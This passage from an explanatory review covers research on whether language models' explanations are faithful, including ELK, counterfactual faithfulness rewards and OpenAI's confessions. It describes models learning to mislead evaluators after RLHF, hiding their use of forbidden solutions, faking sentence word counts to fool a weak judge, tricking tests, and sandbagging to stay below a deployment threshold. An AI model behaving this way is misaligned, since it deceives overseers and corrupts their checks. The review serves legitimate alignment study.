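An imperfect check could reverse the incentive. Suppose the judge can sometimes remove the carpet to see what the robot does, and rejects any account this proves false. If the check catches a share d of the flattering accounts, their approval falls to 0.8(1 − d), which is below the 0.6 for true accounts once d exceeds 25%. If the check also wrongly rejects a tenth of the true accounts, d has to exceed 32.5%.

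People do reward persuasion in this way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The reward came from a second model that imitated human judgements of such arguments. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Their approval rose by 6 percentage points after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones. The trained model had learned to select favourable evidence or invent it.

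This study measured whether the answers were correct, not whether the arguments gave the model's reasons. It is still strong evidence for the mechanism, because the evaluators were easier to mislead after the model was trained, even though they were paid more for correct decisions.

### Telling the judge what changed the answer

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied the same problem in two tasks where they could check a stated reason. In Math Book, a language model had to solve a maths problem, and the prompt contained the solution along with an instruction not to use it. In BiasQA, the model had to choose "he" or "she" for someone whose profession was given, and was told to avoid stereotypes.

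The researchers first tested how the judge, an automatic reward model, affected the explanations by having it choose the best of several responses, without any further training. In Math Book, choosing from 16 responses instead of taking a single one raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The model was clearly using the solution, because its answers were less accurate when the researchers replaced it with the solution to another problem. The judge gave correct answers high scores but scored them lower if they admitted breaking the instruction, so the highest-scoring strategy was to use the solution without admitting it.

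Their remedy gives the judge a causal attribution, a record of whether the forbidden information affected the answer:

1. The model answers the original prompt.
2. It answers again after a program has replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person".
3. If the answer changes, the program adds a sentence to the original response admitting that the model used the forbidden information.
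4. The judge scores the response with this sentence included.

A stricter version adds the sentence only if the first answer was correct (in Math Book) or stereotypical (in BiasQA) and the second was not. The researchers then trained the model to prefer responses the judge ranked highest over those it ranked lowest. They called an explanation unfaithful if the answer depended on the forbidden information in this stricter sense and the explanation didn't mention it. These are the results with the larger of their two judges, when the model gave its most likely response:

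| Training | Unfaithful, BiasQA | Unfaithful, Math Book |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 24.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Judge told of any change | 10.7% | 28.3% |
| Judge told of changes in the strict sense | 12.3% | 23.6% |

The remedy clearly worked in BiasQA, but its effect in Math Book was small or absent. The better-informed judges led to fewer unfaithful explanations than the ordinary ones in 14 of 16 comparisons across both tasks, both judges and two ways of generating answers.

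It is less clear that the model became more honest. The program adds its sentence whether or not the model has already reported using a stereotype, so reporting it does not raise the score. The model can raise its score most reliably by no longer using the stereotype. In BiasQA, the trained models relied on stereotypes less, which reduces unfaithful explanations even if the models are no more likely to report a stereotype when they use one. Such reports also usually became more common, so both changes probably contributed to the reduction.

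The attribution can also be wrong, because the program compares one sampled answer with another during training, and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt by chance. Ferreira and colleagues say the stricter version does better partly because it is less noisy. Both versions also require someone to know in advance which information to remove.

### A reporter that learns what its supervisor believes

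Training a report on correct labels may not be enough to make it truthful, though it seems safer than rewarding the report for approval. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. A complicated plan might let a thief take the diamond but leave the camera showing a fake. The network would have to represent the tampering to predict the video, so the researchers would like to ask it whether the diamond is safe.

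They add a second head, the reporter, to the prediction network and train it on situations simple enough for people to label confidently. At least two reporters would do well:

- The direct translator finds what the network represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and says that.

In simple situations, a person who watches the video knows where the diamond is, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss, like the two agents in Friedl and colleagues' theorem. The reporters differ only when the video misleads people, which is when someone needs the reporter.

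Labelling mistakes make this worse. Suppose people mislabel one situation in a hundred because the video was misleading. The direct translator matches 99% of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all of them, so training favours the simulator. A shield around the policy wouldn't change this, because the fault is in what the head learns. The delivery robot's fall predictor could have the same problem if its labels came from people watching security footage. It might learn to report danger wherever the footage looks dangerous, even if the robot's sensors had detected a dry floor.

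Christiano and colleagues present the human simulator as a counterexample to a training method. They don't claim that training would usually produce it, and they think the direct translator is a plausible outcome too.

The obvious fixes also have counterexamples. One idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the network's internal state, since a human simulator would ignore much of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that defeats this by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among the stories a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers depend on the internal state, and editing that state could change them, but they still don't describe what the state represents.

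### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

Ferreira and colleagues used altered inputs to correct a judge. It is also possible to leave out the judge's opinion and compute the whole reward from them. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted something into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. If it did, the explanation should mention the insertion, and if it didn't, the explanation should leave it out. With I = 1 for a changed answer and M = 1 for a mention, the reward is

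r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

Some insertions were single words, such as "secretly" in a sentence about someone staying late at the office. Others were opinions that always favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Half the insertions in the data changed the model's answer. Without this balance, a model could score well by never mentioning any insertion, which would score 0.9 if 90% of them had no effect.

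The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on two datasets with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They fixed each answer before the model explained it and applied the training loss only to the explanation. The table shows the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A perfect score is 1, and a model that mentions insertions regardless of their effect scores 0.

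| Insertions | Model | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Llama | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Opinions | Qwen | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Single words | Llama | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Single words | Qwen | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The gains were large on questions like those in training. On the new datasets, Qwen kept its gain for opinions and Llama kept part of its own, but almost none of the gain for single words carried over.

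Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. Training on single words raised the scores for opinions only to 0.06 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. Training on opinions raised Llama's score for single words from 0.05 to 0.18 and left Qwen's at 0.21. These figures are from the appendix, but the main text attributes the 0.18 to training on single words and suggests that Llama had learned a general rule for disclosing whatever influences it. If the appendix is right, the result gives that suggestion little support, because Llama was supposed to have learned the rule from single words, the harder case.

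An explanation can also earn the full reward without giving the reason for the answer. In one of the paper's examples, Llama's answer changed when the word "tutorially" appeared in one of the options. After training, its explanation was that the character would give directions without worrying about whether they were "organized in a tutorially fashion". This earned the full reward because the program only checks for the word, but it wouldn't tell a reader that the word had changed the answer.

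Another difficulty is that the labels, like those of Guo and colleagues, describe the model before training. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from answers drifting towards these old labels, but they did not measure the drift. They checked for two shortcuts and found that the explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, but that the models did not start copying large parts of the question to ensure a match.

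Designers could use this reward for the delivery robot by removing the stairs and checking whether its route changes. But in the corridor with both a staircase and a wet floor, removing only one of them doesn't change the route. The reward would then train the robot to leave both reasons out of its explanation.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, set a stricter standard for explanations. They reward a model's written reasoning if a second model can use it to predict the first model's answer to an altered question. When the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it, and training favours the new version. Training raised the second model's score for detecting the influence of cues such as a professor's opinion by 35 points, but improved its predictions for more general changes to the question by only 2 points. The improvement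 from training on cues in favour of an answer also did not extend to cues against one. As with the results for opinions and single words, the models seem to have learned to report particular influences rather than influences in general.

### Confessions

Designers can reward the explanation separately from the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. After answering, a language model writes a confession that lists the objectives the answer should have met, whether it met each one, and any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and a model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

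This removes the penalty for admitting misconduct, which encouraged silence in Math Book. It doesn't make the judge harder to fool, but Barak and colleagues argue that we can still expect honesty because honest confessions are easier to write and verify than good answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking the tests earns more reward on average. If a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. This should be easy if the model points to the line of code that tricks the tests.

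They tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at noticing broken rules during training. The same weak judge also graded the confessions, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. This is good evidence for the argument, at least for a fault that is easy to check. A judge that misses a wrong count among many sentences can confirm it once the confession identifies the sentence.

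In the red carpet example, by contrast, the judge approved the flattering account of the robot more often. The judge can easily check a confession that the robot entered a closed corridor by looking at its route, but to check whether the carpet caused it to do so, the judge would have to change the carpet and run the robot again. The argument for confessions is therefore much weaker when the confession has to give a cause.

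Training made full admissions more common in most of OpenAI's evaluations of bad behaviour, but less common in the one for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In that evaluation, the model is informed that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that most of the apparent failures to confess were borderline. The model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

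Confessions also did less well in tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the model's confession, its written reasoning or both. In many tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions helped in some. This did not surprise the researchers, since confessions are meant to report wrongdoing and following a hint is not necessarily wrong.
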